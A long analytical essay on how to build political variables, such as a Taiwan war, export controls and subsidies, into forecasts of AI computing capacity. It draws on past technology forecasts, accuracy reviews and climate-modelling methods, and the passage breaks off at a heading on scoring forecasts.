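Forecasters can check their probabilities for unlikely events as a group, even though nobody can check a single probability for a war over Taiwan, which makes many people doubt that it means anything. If someone gives 3% to each of 200 unrelated events, about six should happen, and if twenty do, the forecaster's small probabilities are too low. A good result on this test doesn't prove that the same person is right about Taiwan, but the test gives a reason to prefer forecasters with a long record of scored predictions, and to run a compute model with several hazard rates, say 1%, 3% and 8%.

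Secrecy is a harder problem. The political scientist Erik Gartzke has argued that wars are unpredictable almost by definition. If both governments could foresee how a war would end, they could agree to that result without fighting, so the wars that happen depend on things observers can't see. The Iran war fits his argument, since the only sharp warning in the betting came an hour before it began. But a government can hide the date of an invasion more easily than the preparations, and Metaculus lists China's new landing barges as a main reason for higher forecasts. A three-year compute forecast requires the probability of a war in that period, and not knowing the date makes it only slightly less accurate.

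Some decisions also depend on one person. Hobepappel (2026), in *Taiwan Strait Threat Assessment*, notes that Mao Zedong sent light infantry to Korea in 1950 against much stronger American forces, and went to war with India in 1962 just after a famine. A base rate calculated from military readiness would not have predicted either decision. But both times Mao was responding to what he saw as an immediate threat, and Hobepappel infers that Xi Jinping will probably hold back in the coming years if Taiwan doesn't declare independence or cross Beijing's other red lines.

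Forecasters can therefore estimate the chance of the trigger instead of guessing the leader's intentions. For example, Taiwan might have a 5% chance of declaring independence in a given year, with a 40% chance of attack if it does and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The total chance of attack is then 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 3%. A forecaster who has written this down knows in advance to raise the estimate from 3% to 40% if Taiwan declares independence.

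## Politics in past technology forecasts

Adding political variables to a compute forecast is worthwhile only if politics causes much of the error in forecasts that leave it out. The best evidence is forecasts whose target dates have passed. The table lists eight, with energy use in exajoules (EJ, a billion billion joules).

| What forecasters predicted | Made in | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
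| US nuclear capacity in 2000 | 1974 | 850–1,400 GW | 98 GW | 9 to 14 times too high |
| World nuclear capacity in 2000 | 1974 | 3,600 GW | about 350 GW | 10 times too high |
| French electricity use in 2000 | 1973 | 750 TWh | 430 TWh | 1.7 times too high |
| US energy use in 2000 | 1972 | 201 EJ | 103 EJ | 2 times too high |
| American supersonic airliners sold by 1990 | late 1960s | about 500 | none | – |
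| First crew on Mars | 1969 | 1982 | not yet | over 44 years late |
| World solar capacity in 2024 | 2010 | 180 GW | about 2,000 GW | 11 times too low |
| American companies' share of world chip sales under the export restrictions of 2020 | 2020 | about 40% within five years | about 50% | 10 points too low |

Governments had a hand in all eight outcomes, but so did costs, demand and engineering.

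### Nuclear power

The nuclear forecasts came from organisations with an interest in the result. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology. Goodman and Krymm give both agencies' 1974 forecasts in *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of long-range American energy forecasts, describes a 1962 AEC projection as designed to sell nuclear plants.

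Weaker demand for electricity explains a large part of the error. Goodman and Krymm expected nuclear plants to make up close to 40% of the world's generating capacity in 2000, which implies a total of about 9,000 GW. The actual total was roughly 3,500 GW, and nuclear plants made up a tenth of it.

forecast: 9,000 GW × 40% = 3,600 GW

outcome: 3,500 GW × 10% = 350 GW

The forecast overstated total capacity 2.6-fold and the nuclear share 4-fold. On a log scale, where multiplied errors add, demand accounts for about 40% of the error and the nuclear share for about 60%.

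The smaller share has several causes, which are hard to separate because safety rules raise costs, but the timing of reactor orders helps somewhat. According to *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett 1994), American utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. They completed none of the reactors they ordered after that, and they placed their last order in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident, which led to much stricter federal rules, happened in 1979, so it can't have started the collapse in orders.

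Nuclear costs were already a problem. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Gielecki and Hewlett also list slower growth in demand, local opposition to new sites, the unsolved problem of nuclear waste, and state regulators who no longer guaranteed that utilities could recover construction costs from customers.

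The French government stayed committed to nuclear power, but France built only 58 of the about 170 reactors that its 1974 programme envisaged by 2000. Global Chance, a French association critical of nuclear power, points out that the state utility, EDF, never abandoned an order and that the country ended up with more nuclear capacity than it needed. Planners had expected electricity use in 2000 to be 1.7 times what it turned out to be.

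Even with a determined state, France fell short of its plan by a factor of three, while the United States fell short of the AEC's range by a factor of nine to fourteen. The ratio between the two shortfalls, three to five, roughly measures the effect of American conditions, which included protest, regulation, cheap coal and private utilities that had to satisfy lenders. Politics also affected the French figure, since the state built more than demand justified.

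Goodman and Krymm anticipated political limits on nuclear power. They name licensing, public attitudes and governments' commitment among the constraints on its growth, and write that several such constraints could not yet be quantified. They then published a most likely case and a higher one, 5,300 GW, in which every constraint specific to nuclear power disappears within ten years. The high case was meant to test whether uranium supplies would suffice. The constraints they had listed could only reduce capacity, but they gave no lower case for the world.

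Forecasters were also slow to correct the error. The forecast of American nuclear capacity in 1980 rose from 40 GW in 1962 to 151 GW in 1971, then fell to 102 GW by 1974. Actual capacity was about 52 GW, so the 1962 forecast was the closest of the three. The IAEA's low estimates of world nuclear capacity fell with each new edition through the 1980s (IAEA, 1989).

The number of working American reactors rose from 39 in 1973 to 111 in 1991, even as orders for new ones collapsed, because utilities were finishing plants they had ordered earlier. Anyone who followed only installed capacity would have seen healthy growth for more than a decade after the collapse.

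### Energy use after the 1973 embargo

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped exports to the United States, and within months the price of crude oil had quadrupled. The last official American forecast before the embargo had assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, as it had for the previous two decades. It projected 201 EJ for 2000, but actual use that year was 103 EJ.

Later forecasts show that the embargo explains only part of the error. In 1975 one of the original forecasters allowed for higher prices and new government policies and still expected 172 EJ. This revision removed 29 EJ, or about 30%, of the original 98 EJ error. In 1979 the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson used oil and electricity prices for 2000 that turned out to be about right, but their forecast of 168 EJ still left two thirds of the original error.

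Those forecasters misjudged the response to the shock. Companies and households found ways to use less energy for the same purposes, and governments set efficiency standards for cars and appliances. Models fitted to the cheap-energy years could not represent such changes. Someone forecasting China's compute has a similar problem, because they can learn little from the text of an export control about how far Chinese companies will adapt.

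A few forecasters did better. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and correctly inferred that growth in electricity use would slow. The physicist Amory Lovins, who argued for efficiency and renewable energy, made a forecast that came very close to actual energy use in 2000. He was wrong about the sources of that energy, since his scenario had no nuclear power left by then.

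A forecast can also be right by luck. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future was almost exactly right about American energy use in 1980. It underestimated growth before the 1973 oil embargo, but the embargo then cut growth below its forecast, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Its central projection for 2000 was 37% too high.

Shell prepared for the 1973 oil embargo without predicting its date. From the 1960s its planners wrote scenarios, including some in which a few producing countries gained power over the market and limited output for political reasons. Craig and colleagues report that this made managers alert to surprises and helped the company respond faster when the embargo came. A compute forecaster who can't put a probability on a war over Taiwan could still use scenarios in this way.

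Politicians also publish forecasts to support a goal. Within a month of the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon announced Project Independence, with a chart showing American oil imports falling to zero by 1980. The chart had little or no analysis behind it, and imports in 1980 were higher than in 1973. Announced targets for chip production or data centres deserve the same caution.

### Supersonic airliners and Mars

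In the late 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration expected airlines to buy about 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing was designing the aircraft, the federal government was paying most of the development cost, and 26 airlines had reserved places in the queue for 122 planes. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop the funding, and Boeing never finished a prototype.

The vote explains why no American supersonic airliner flew, but probably not why the predicted market for 500 of them never appeared. Britain and France kept paying for their rival, Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, all with the two countries' state-owned airlines. In January 1973, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, before the oil embargo made its heavy fuel use far more expensive.

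Politics also shrank the market for supersonic airliners. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms, which limited the aircraft mainly to ocean routes. In 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. If Congress had voted in 1971 to keep funding the American supersonic airliner, the most likely result would have been an American equivalent of Concorde, with dozens of sales at best.

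The plans for Mars depended far more on a single decision. In August 1969, weeks after the first Moon landing, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a schedule that would put a crew on Mars in 1982. A committee under Vice-President Spiro Agnew then offered President Nixon several plans for a landing in the 1980s. The faster plans would have roughly doubled NASA's budget. Nixon approved only the Space Shuttle, in 1972.

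Nobody can know whether von Braun's engineers would have met the date if they had been funded, but they never got the money, so politics explains almost the whole error. A forecaster could also have predicted the shortfall. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966 and had fallen by almost half by 1969. Extending that trend would have been a better guide than the engineering plan, since the share was below 1% by 1975.

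### Solar power

Solar power is the main case in which politics made a forecast too low. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected about 180 GW of solar capacity worldwide by 2024. The world reached that level around the start of 2015 and had roughly 2,000 GW by 2024.

The IEA's main scenario accounted for politics by assuming that governments would carry out the policies they had already announced. It did not assume that they would adopt new ones, so it left out what happened next. Germany had guaranteed generous prices for solar electricity since 2000, and it installed almost half of the world's new solar capacity in 2009 and 2010. Chinese manufacturers, helped by cheap loans from state banks, built factories to serve that demand, and panel prices fell. Cheaper panels let other governments afford to support solar power, and later made support unnecessary in many places.

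Extending the trend would have given a more accurate forecast than the IEA's, though still a poor one. World solar capacity grew about 30-fold between 2000 and 2010, to 40 GW. At the same rate it would have reached about 4,700 GW in 2024, more than twice the actual figure, while the IEA's forecast was too low by a factor of eleven.

Cost forecasts show the same pattern. In 2022 Rupert Way and three co-authors examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs actually fell 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection implies a total fall of 23%, compared with an actual fall of 80%. Farmer and Lafond's long-run rate for solar modules, about 10% a year, would have implied a fall of 65%.

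It is hard to say how much politics explains the IEA's underestimates of solar growth. Without German subsidies and Chinese loans, solar power would probably have grown more slowly, and the IEA's forecasts might have been more accurate. But the trend that proved more accurate than those forecasts was also a result of decades of public support, starting with the American space programme. The IEA treated each policy as a one-off, although governments had repeatedly renewed and extended such policies.

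### Cost trends that held

Most technologies are never the subject of a famous political decision, and their costs often follow a steady path. Moore's law lasted through the Cold War, two oil crises and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Farmer and Lafond tested how reliable such trends are, using 53 technologies from transistors to beer. Starting from a past date, they extended the average of the previous five yearly cost changes and compared the result with what happened. Repeating this for every possible date gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

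They found that the errors follow a simple rule. The typical error in the logarithm of cost is

K × √(t + t² ÷ m)

where t is the number of years ahead, m the number of past changes used to estimate the trend, and K the typical size of a year's surprise. The first term under the root grows because surprises accumulate. The second reflects the error in the estimated trend itself. Trends did sometimes break, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless.

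The forecasting rule includes political shocks only implicitly. The cost of memory chips fell by about 36% a year over 37 years, a period that includes the 1986 agreement in which the United States pressed Japan to keep chip prices up. Prices rose for a while and then started falling again. A typical yearly deviation put costs about 46% above the trend or 32% below it, so a disturbance like this one doesn't stand out from the others.

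Technologies that improve faster have larger surprises. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49-fold a year, and at that rate Farmer and Lafond's fitted line puts K at about 0.32. With five years of data, the rule then gives a three-year forecast a typical error of about a factor of two in either direction. The effect of a 25% tariff on chips would be hard to detect among errors that large.

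These results have a weakness that matters for politics. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose about 14% a year in their data. They could see the whole record, whereas a forecaster in 1970 would have kept nuclear power on the list. They report that the basic results did not depend on which series they included. But a technology that politicians stop early may never produce a cost series at all, as with the Boeing airliner.

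Another method, Wright's law, predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time. Each doubling of production cuts cost by a fixed percentage, so subsidies that raise production should make costs fall faster. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so production data seem to add little to a simple time trend. One reason may be that production usually grows steadily, which makes the two methods hard to tell apart. Sudden policy changes, which would make their forecasts differ, are rare in the data.

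### Forecasts that included politics and still failed

Including politics doesn't guarantee a better forecast. In March 2020 the Boston Consulting Group forecast that if existing American export restrictions on China continued, American companies' share of world chip sales would drop from 48% to about 40% within three to five years, as Chinese buyers turned to other suppliers. It expected a complete ban to cut the share to about 30%. The United States tightened the restrictions, yet by 2023 the American share was about 50%.

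The consultants had a reasonable model of the policy. But they did not foresee the surge in demand for AI chips, most of which American companies design, and they probably overestimated how quickly Chinese buyers could find substitutes. Even a perfect prediction of American policy would not have fixed the forecast, because the error came mainly from the technology and the market.

Other forecasts assumed that a rule would achieve its aim. The American export controls of October 2022 aimed to stop Chinese factories from making processors of the 14-nanometre generation or better. Less than a year later, Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Forecasts that treated the controls as a limit on Chinese technology were wrong, partly because SMIC had bought most of the necessary machines before the controls began.

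Chinese planners made the opposite error by overestimating how quickly state funding could expand domestic chip production. They aimed for Chinese factories to supply 40% of the country's chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, but the research firm IC Insights put the 2020 share at about 16%. Their large budgets could not quickly replace foreign machines and experience.

### Reviews of forecast accuracy

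Individual cases can mislead, so reviews that score many forecasts by one standard are more useful. Their results look contradictory at first.

| Review | Forecasts scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and co-authors, 2013 | Predicted dates of technology events | 38–39% right up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Albright, 2002 | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 | Under 50% right overall, about 80% in computing and communications |
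| Kott and Perconti, 2018 | 81 military technologies predicted in the 1990s for 2020 | 76% right on average |

Differences in scoring explain most of the gap between 14% and 76%. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked whether each event happened close to its predicted date. They allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length, so an event predicted for 20 years ahead could come up to six years early or late.

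Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, judged forecasts only by whether the technology existed. Ten senior US Army scientists assessed whether any developed country had a tested, working system, sold one, or used one experimentally. By this standard, a 1969 prediction that airlines would fly supersonic aircraft by 1990 was correct, and so was every forecast that nuclear power would work. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because they think technology and politics "deserve to be forecasted separately".

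This is a good reason to split a forecast into parts. Engineers seem fairly good at judging what people will be able to build, but how much of it anyone builds, and when, also depends on budgets, laws and wars. Compute forecasts are mostly about quantities, which are harder to predict.

Kott and Perconti's 76% also somewhat overstates how well the forecasters did, because it doesn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. Kott and Perconti say such omissions are just as serious as false predictions. They did make the scoring stricter by removing the forecasters' caveats and turning each prediction into a plain statement.

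The reviews found information technology easier to forecast than other technologies. Kott and Perconti scored predictions about sensing, communications and computing at 0.87 and those about weapons, vehicles and protection at 0.65. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar difference in the 1967 list by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. He suggests that the costs of computing and communications were already falling steadily in 1967, which made them easier to extrapolate. Fye and colleagues found the same advantage for computing and robotics but couldn't explain it from their data.

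Fye and colleagues tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. Predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late, so technology forecasts as a group aren't simply too optimistic, which is reassuring for trend extrapolation.

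The political scientist William Ascher instead emphasized assumptions in his 1978 book on forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. According to Shubik's (1979) review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, the book's main conclusion is that a forecast's accuracy depends largely on its core assumptions, and the choice of method is secondary. Ascher also described "assumption drag", the habit of keeping old assumptions after they have stopped fitting the facts. The IAEA's shrinking projections and the solar forecasts both fit this description well.

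Ascher and Fye may both be right, since a quantitative method also fails when it depends on an assumption that no longer holds. Craig and colleagues warn about complexity, citing a study of utilities' forecasts between 1972 and 1982 in which economic models did no better than trend lines and judgement. They also describe how Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, almost exactly reproduced the results of a multimillion-dollar energy study from its main assumptions with a hand calculator. A compute model with dozens of political variables could have the same fault if two or three guesses determine its results.

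None of these reviews measures what share of the errors politics caused. Kott and Perconti excluded politics by design, and Fye and colleagues studied features of the forecasts, not the events that made them wrong. Craig and colleagues come closest. They conclude that forecasters between 1950 and 1980 underestimated the importance of surprises that their models left out, but some of the surprises they discuss, such as the gains in efficiency, were technical and economic as well as political.

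The choice of examples can bias estimates of how much politics affects technology forecasts. People remember the forecasts for nuclear power, the supersonic airliner and Mars because they failed and a government decision offers a clear story. Few people write about the many forecasts that survived a change of government. Counting political causes only among failures would make politics look more powerful than it is. Databases of cost curves have the opposite bias because they contain mostly technologies that people kept making and improving. Kahn and Wiener's list is a fairer sample because they chose all 100 items in advance, but someone would have to work out why each failed prediction failed.

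### Which technologies politics redirected

The cases suggest three traits that give governments the most influence over a technology: large fixed sites, public funding and few producers.

| Technology | Large fixed sites | Governments pay | Few producers | What politics changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, US | Yes | Partly; private utilities placed most orders | Yes, four reactor makers | Number of plants |
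| Nuclear power, France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept construction going |
| Supersonic airliners | No, but noise limits routes | Yes | Yes | Whether the US built any |
| Mars landing | No | Yes, only buyer | Yes | Whether it happened |
| Solar panels | No | Partly, through guaranteed prices | No at first, later mostly Chinese | Speed of growth, place of production |
| Memory chips | Factories only | Little | Yes | Prices for a few years, place of production |
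| AI compute | Data centres yes, chips no | Little so far | Yes, one or a few at several stages | So far, mainly who gets the chips |

The sample is small, and the cases were chosen after their outcomes were known. AI compute also differs from nuclear power in important ways. Data centres need local permission, as reactors do, and have begun to meet similar opposition. But a data centre takes a few years to build, not ten or more, so a hostile government has less time to change the plan. It can also serve users in other states or countries, whereas a reactor has to be near the people who use its electricity. Local refusals are therefore more likely to move compute than to prevent it, as long as some places still welcome it.

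The history of nuclear reactors suggests that where resistance spreads, new projects are worth watching more closely than completed ones. If American companies stopped starting new sites today, capacity would keep growing for a few years as they finished those under construction, just as reactors kept opening long after orders had collapsed.

AI compute looks least like the Mars plans in how it is funded. Private companies do most of the capital spending, so no single vote in Congress could end it. But a few companies make most of the decisions, and their investors could withdraw as suddenly as Congress did in 1971. That would be a financial shock, although a war or a new law could trigger it. China is closer to the French case, because its government could concentrate chips and money in one project and keep paying after private investors would have stopped.

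AI compute is most exposed to politics through its producers, because one to three companies dominate each of the chokepoints in lithography, chipmaking and memory. By comparison, the American reactor industry had four suppliers, and solar panels had many when their prices began to fall. Chip costs fell for decades while the industry became more concentrated, but in most of those years governments rarely tried to cut a large economy off from advanced chips, so the falling costs are little evidence that concentration is harmless when they do.

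## Building a forecast with political variables

Several past forecasts failed because the forecasters built an unstated guess about politics into a technical trend. A compute forecaster can estimate the trend and the politics separately, then combine them. *Statistical Modeling*, a handbook chapter on forecasting methods, describes an extrapolation of past data as a "surprise-free" baseline, which holds only if the system behind the data stays the same. Futures researchers introduced trend impact analysis to address this limit. It starts from the baseline and adds a list of possible events, each with a probability and an effect on the trend.

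### The procedure

1. Choose the quantity, unit, place and date, such as the computing power of all AI chips installed in China at the end of 2029, in H100-equivalents.
2. Extend the trend as if no new political event will happen, and check the result against physical limits.
3. List a few political states that could change the quantity. Define each by something observable, such as a published rule, so that people can later agree on whether it happened.
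4. Give each state a probability, using hazard rates, crowds or markets.
5. Give each state an effect. It can lower the growth rate, cut the level once or delay everything, and it may take months or years to start.
6. Let the states change from year to year, since governments lift rules and wars end.
7. Simulate many futures and report the result for each state beside the combined result.

The physical check in the second step can change a forecast substantially. Europe 2031 assumes that about 700 extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines will exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could make chips drawing 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031. Suppose that, from 30 GW at the start of 2026, compute grew 2.5-fold each year and computing power per watt rose 1.35-fold each year. The world would then need about 620 GW of new chips within five years, well above that limit. Growth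 of 2.5-fold a year may be reasonable for three years, but a five-year baseline should slow down even without a political event.

### A three-state example

This example is a forecast of the world's AI computing capacity in three years, as a multiple of today's. The baseline growth rate, 2.5 times a year, is the only measured figure. The probabilities and effects are invented.

| State | Probability | Growth in each year | Capacity after three years | Delay |
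|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 75% | 2.5×, 2.5×, 2.5× | 15.6× | – |
| Tighter policy | 20% | 2×, 2×, 2× | 8× | 9 months |
| Supply shock | 5% | none, none, 2.5× | 2.5× | 24 months |

If 100 futures are listed from smallest to largest, the first 5 end at 2.5, the next 20 at 8, and the other 75 at 15.6. The median is therefore 15.6, the same as before adding politics.

The arithmetic mean falls to 13.4. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that grow by multiplication, falls further:

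15.6^0.75 × 8^0.20 × 2.5^0.05 ≈ 12.5

By the delay formula, 12.5 is three months of growth behind 15.6. Three months is also the average delay in the table (20% of 9 months plus 5% of 24 months).

The lower tail changes most. Suppose the trend is uncertain even without a political shock, with a 90% interval from 8.5 to 28.7 (growth of roughly 2 to 3 times a year). If all three states have this same spread, the combined interval runs from 3.9 to 27.2. The bottom of the range falls by more than half and the top by about 5%. The median also falls slightly, to 13.6, because the states' outcomes now overlap.

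The next table returns to the simple version, without that spread, and varies the probabilities.

| No shock | Tighter policy | Supply shock | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 5% | 15.6× | 12.5× |
| 75% | 10% | 15% | 15.6× | 11.1× |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 15.6× | 10.6× |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 8× | 9.6× |

The median moves only when the two shocks together become more likely than not, which over three years requires a combined hazard of about 21% a year. If the chance of no shock falls from 51% to 49% and the chance of tighter policy rises by the same amount, the median halves, while the geometric mean falls from 10.6 to 10.5. A forecaster who publishes only a median can therefore hide a large political risk, or appear to revise their forecast drastically when a probability has moved by two percentage points.

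### Letting the states change

In the example, each state lasts all three years, although a policy could start in the third year or end in the second. Forecasters can represent such changes with a table of yearly probabilities of moving from one state to another (a Markov chain). These figures are also invented.

| State this year | Next year: no shock | Next year: tighter policy | Next year: supply shock |
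|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Tighter policy | 30% | 68% | 2% |
| Supply shock, first year | – | – | 100% |
| Supply shock, second year | 100% | – | – |

If the world starts with no shock, the chance of staying that way for all three years is 0.9³, or 73%, slightly lower than the 75% in the simple version. Yet the geometric mean is higher, at 13.2, because a shock that begins in the third year has only one year to do damage, and some of the tighter policies end early. The simple version overstates the harm by treating every event as if it started on the first day.

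Three years and three states are few enough to work out by hand. With more years or states, a computer draws a random path through the table, multiplies the growth factors along it, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulation can also make tighter policy more likely after a year of fast growth, to represent laws that respond to AI progress.

### Forecasting one country's compute

Political change is normal for a country under export controls, so it affects the middle of the forecast as well as the tail. In the Institute for Progress's scenarios for 2026, China's new compute is 0.44 million B300-equivalents under a ban with some smuggling, 1.30 million with conservative sales and 2.12 million with baseline sales. If the probabilities of these scenarios are 60%, 25% and 15%, the median is 0.44 million and the mean is 0.91 million. If they shift to 45%, 35% and 20%, the mean rises by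 about a fifth, but the median nearly triples to 1.30 million.

The same decisions do much less to the world total. Even if supply is fully elastic, baseline sales raise world production by only 28%.

A single growth rate also works badly for such a country. A better forecast models each of its sources of compute separately and links smuggling and domestic production to the chance of a ban. Legal imports need at least two political variables, one for whether the US government permits them and one for whether the Chinese government does.

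### The precedent in climate modelling

Climate researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because future warming depends on emissions, which depend on policy. Franck and Reed (2020) write that human behaviour and decisions can add as much uncertainty to climate projections as the science does.

Climate researchers' standard tool is the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), a set of five stories about the world up to 2100, published in 2017.

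| Pathway | Story |
|---|---|
| SSP1 | Countries cooperate, inequality falls and growth becomes cleaner |
| SSP2 | Past trends roughly continue |
| SSP3 | Nationalism and regional rivalry weaken trade and slow technology |
| SSP4 | Inequality grows within and between countries |
| SSP5 | Economies grow fast on fossil fuels |

Researchers gave each story figures for population, education, urbanisation and income, and modellers used these to estimate energy use and emissions. The basic stories contain no new climate policy. Modellers add it separately, usually by setting a limit on warming and looking for the cheapest way to meet it, so they can compare the same world with and without the policy. In the SSP3 world, no model produced a path that kept warming below about 2 °C.

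The SSPs cover only part of the procedure above because they are conditional forecasts without probabilities. A planner can see what happens in each world but can't calculate an average or median across worlds.

Critics also complained that the models measured the wrong obstacles. Jewell and Cherp, in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, point out that the models add up economic costs for the whole world or for large regions. Policies usually fail because particular people would lose something, such as votes or jobs, in a country whose government can't bear the loss. Countries that had pledged to give up coal mostly had coal plants more than 35 years old and got less than 20% of their electricity from coal. China's coal plants were 12 years old on average and supplied about 70% of its electricity.

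Jewell and Cherp treat political limits as probabilities that change over time, because a determined government sometimes does what its circumstances make unlikely. Most countries that built nuclear power plants had a GDP above $50 billion, but Pakistan, driven by India's nuclear bomb programme, built one with a GDP of $13 billion. For any policy, Jewell and Cherp would ask exactly what has to happen, where and when, and which actors could do it. The same questions help estimate the probability of a cap on training runs, which would need several governments able to withstand opposition from the companies and investors that would lose from it.

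In *Climate policy models need to get real about people*, Peng, Iyer and colleagues (2021) object that climate policy models treat people as rational optimisers. A fuel tax can be the cheapest policy in a model, but protests made the French government retreat from an increase in 2018. Peng and colleagues scored possible improvements by how useful they would be and how easy to model. The quality of government was hard to represent, while data on the age of power plants could show how quickly a country's emissions can change. The counterpart for compute would be data on installed lithography machines and data centres under construction. They also warn that large changes to a model can make it hard to see what drives the results, which is a reason to add political variables one at a time.

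Two later studies did add politics. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, built a model that generates climate policy instead of taking it as an input. In the model, public opinion shifts as people influence each other and notice the weather, policy follows opinion with a bias towards the status quo, and policy makes clean technology cheaper. They ran it 100,000 times and sorted the results into five groups.

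| Group | Share of runs | Warming by the 2090s |
|---|---|---|
| Most common path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C |
| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C |

Moore and colleagues' baseline without climate policy reaches 3.9 °C. Including politics therefore changed the central result greatly, because some policy appears in nearly every run. In the three-state example, the median doesn't change because a political shock is the exception. A forecast of Chinese compute resembles the climate case more than a forecast of world compute does. Technology still mattered in Moore and colleagues' model, since the groups at 2.3 and 3.0 °C had almost the same policies.

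*Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues, 2024) started from the opposite baseline, a world that cuts emissions at the lowest cost. Using eight models, it limited how high a carbon price each region could impose, and how fast the region could cut emissions, according to a measure of how effective its government is. Without feasibility limits, the most ambitious scenarios had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6 °C. With them, the best chance fell to between 5 and 45%, depending on the model and the assumptions.

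The limits also amplified each other's effects. Limits on technology alone changed the carbon price needed for a 2 °C target by less than a factor of two in most models. Limits on governments raised it two- to threefold in the best-governed countries, and both together raised it three- to fourfold. A compute forecaster who estimates the effects of a power shortage and a chip shortage separately could miss a similar interaction.

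Adding politics had different effects in the two studies because their baselines differed. It lowered expected warming in the one that started from no policy, and made the best outcome less likely in the one that started from ideal policy. Compute trends start somewhere in between, since they already include the politics of the years they cover. A forecaster should therefore define "no shock" as no further change in policy, and avoid counting existing export controls twice.

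### Objections

A combined figure such as 12.47 looks much more exact than the guesses behind it. Rounding and varying the inputs both help. If the chance of a supply shock varies from 2 to 10%, with the no-shock state making up the difference, the geometric mean in the example ranges from 11.4 to 13.2, which is narrow enough to be useful. The tail is much less certain because the chance of ending at 2.5 is the guess itself, so the forecaster should report it as a range too. Leaving politics out doesn't avoid the problem, since it amounts to giving every shock a probability of zero.

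Correlated events are a more serious difficulty. For example, a war over Taiwan would probably also bring tighter export controls. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon 1994) describes a way to deal with this, which Gordon and Olaf Helmer first used in the 1960s in a game for Kaiser Aluminum. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether each event happened, and an event that did happen changed the probabilities of the others. Analysts now ask experts for the probability of each event and then for its probability if another event occurs.

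Some pairs of answers contradict each other. If P(A) and P(B) are the chances of two events, the chance of A given B must satisfy

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) ÷ P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) ÷ P(B)

Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance of war and a 20% chance of tighter controls. The chance of war given tighter controls can't exceed 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%, so an expert who answers 40% has to revise one of the three numbers. Gordon considers this kind of correction one of the method's main benefits.

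If war has a 5% chance and would raise the chance of tighter controls from 20% to 80%, the chance of both is 4%, compared with 1% if the events were independent. A forecaster who assumes independence will therefore underestimate the worst case by a factor of four. The correlation also raises the chance of neither event, from 76% to 79%. The method requires n² − n conditional probabilities for n events. Ten events need 90 and forty need 1,560, which is a good reason to keep the list short. The Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) applies a related method, which combines experts' qualitative judgements, to interacting global crises.

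Governments may also read the forecast and change course. If a published 20% chance of tighter policy alarmed officials enough to raise the chance to 30%, the geometric mean in the example would fall from 12.5 to 11.7. The conditional results, 15.6 without the policy and 8 with it, would not change, which is the strongest reason to publish them separately. The forecaster can also estimate how officials would respond to the forecast, although that adds another guess.

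Analysts' politics can bias their estimates of both the probabilities and the effects of policies. An analyst who wants tighter controls may exaggerate how well they work, and one who opposes them may exaggerate how quickly the target adapts. If one analyst puts the chance of tighter policy in the example at 10% and another at 40%, their geometric means are 13.3 and 10.9, a difference of less than three months of growth. Running the model with each side's inputs shows whether their disagreement changes the forecast much. A user can also take the estimate of a policy's effect from a think tank that campaigns for it, such as the Institute for Progress, and the probability from someone else.

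Shared bias is harder to find. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies move in the same social circles and face similar incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If so, averaging ten of their forecasts removes less error than averaging ten independent ones.

### Scoring the forecast

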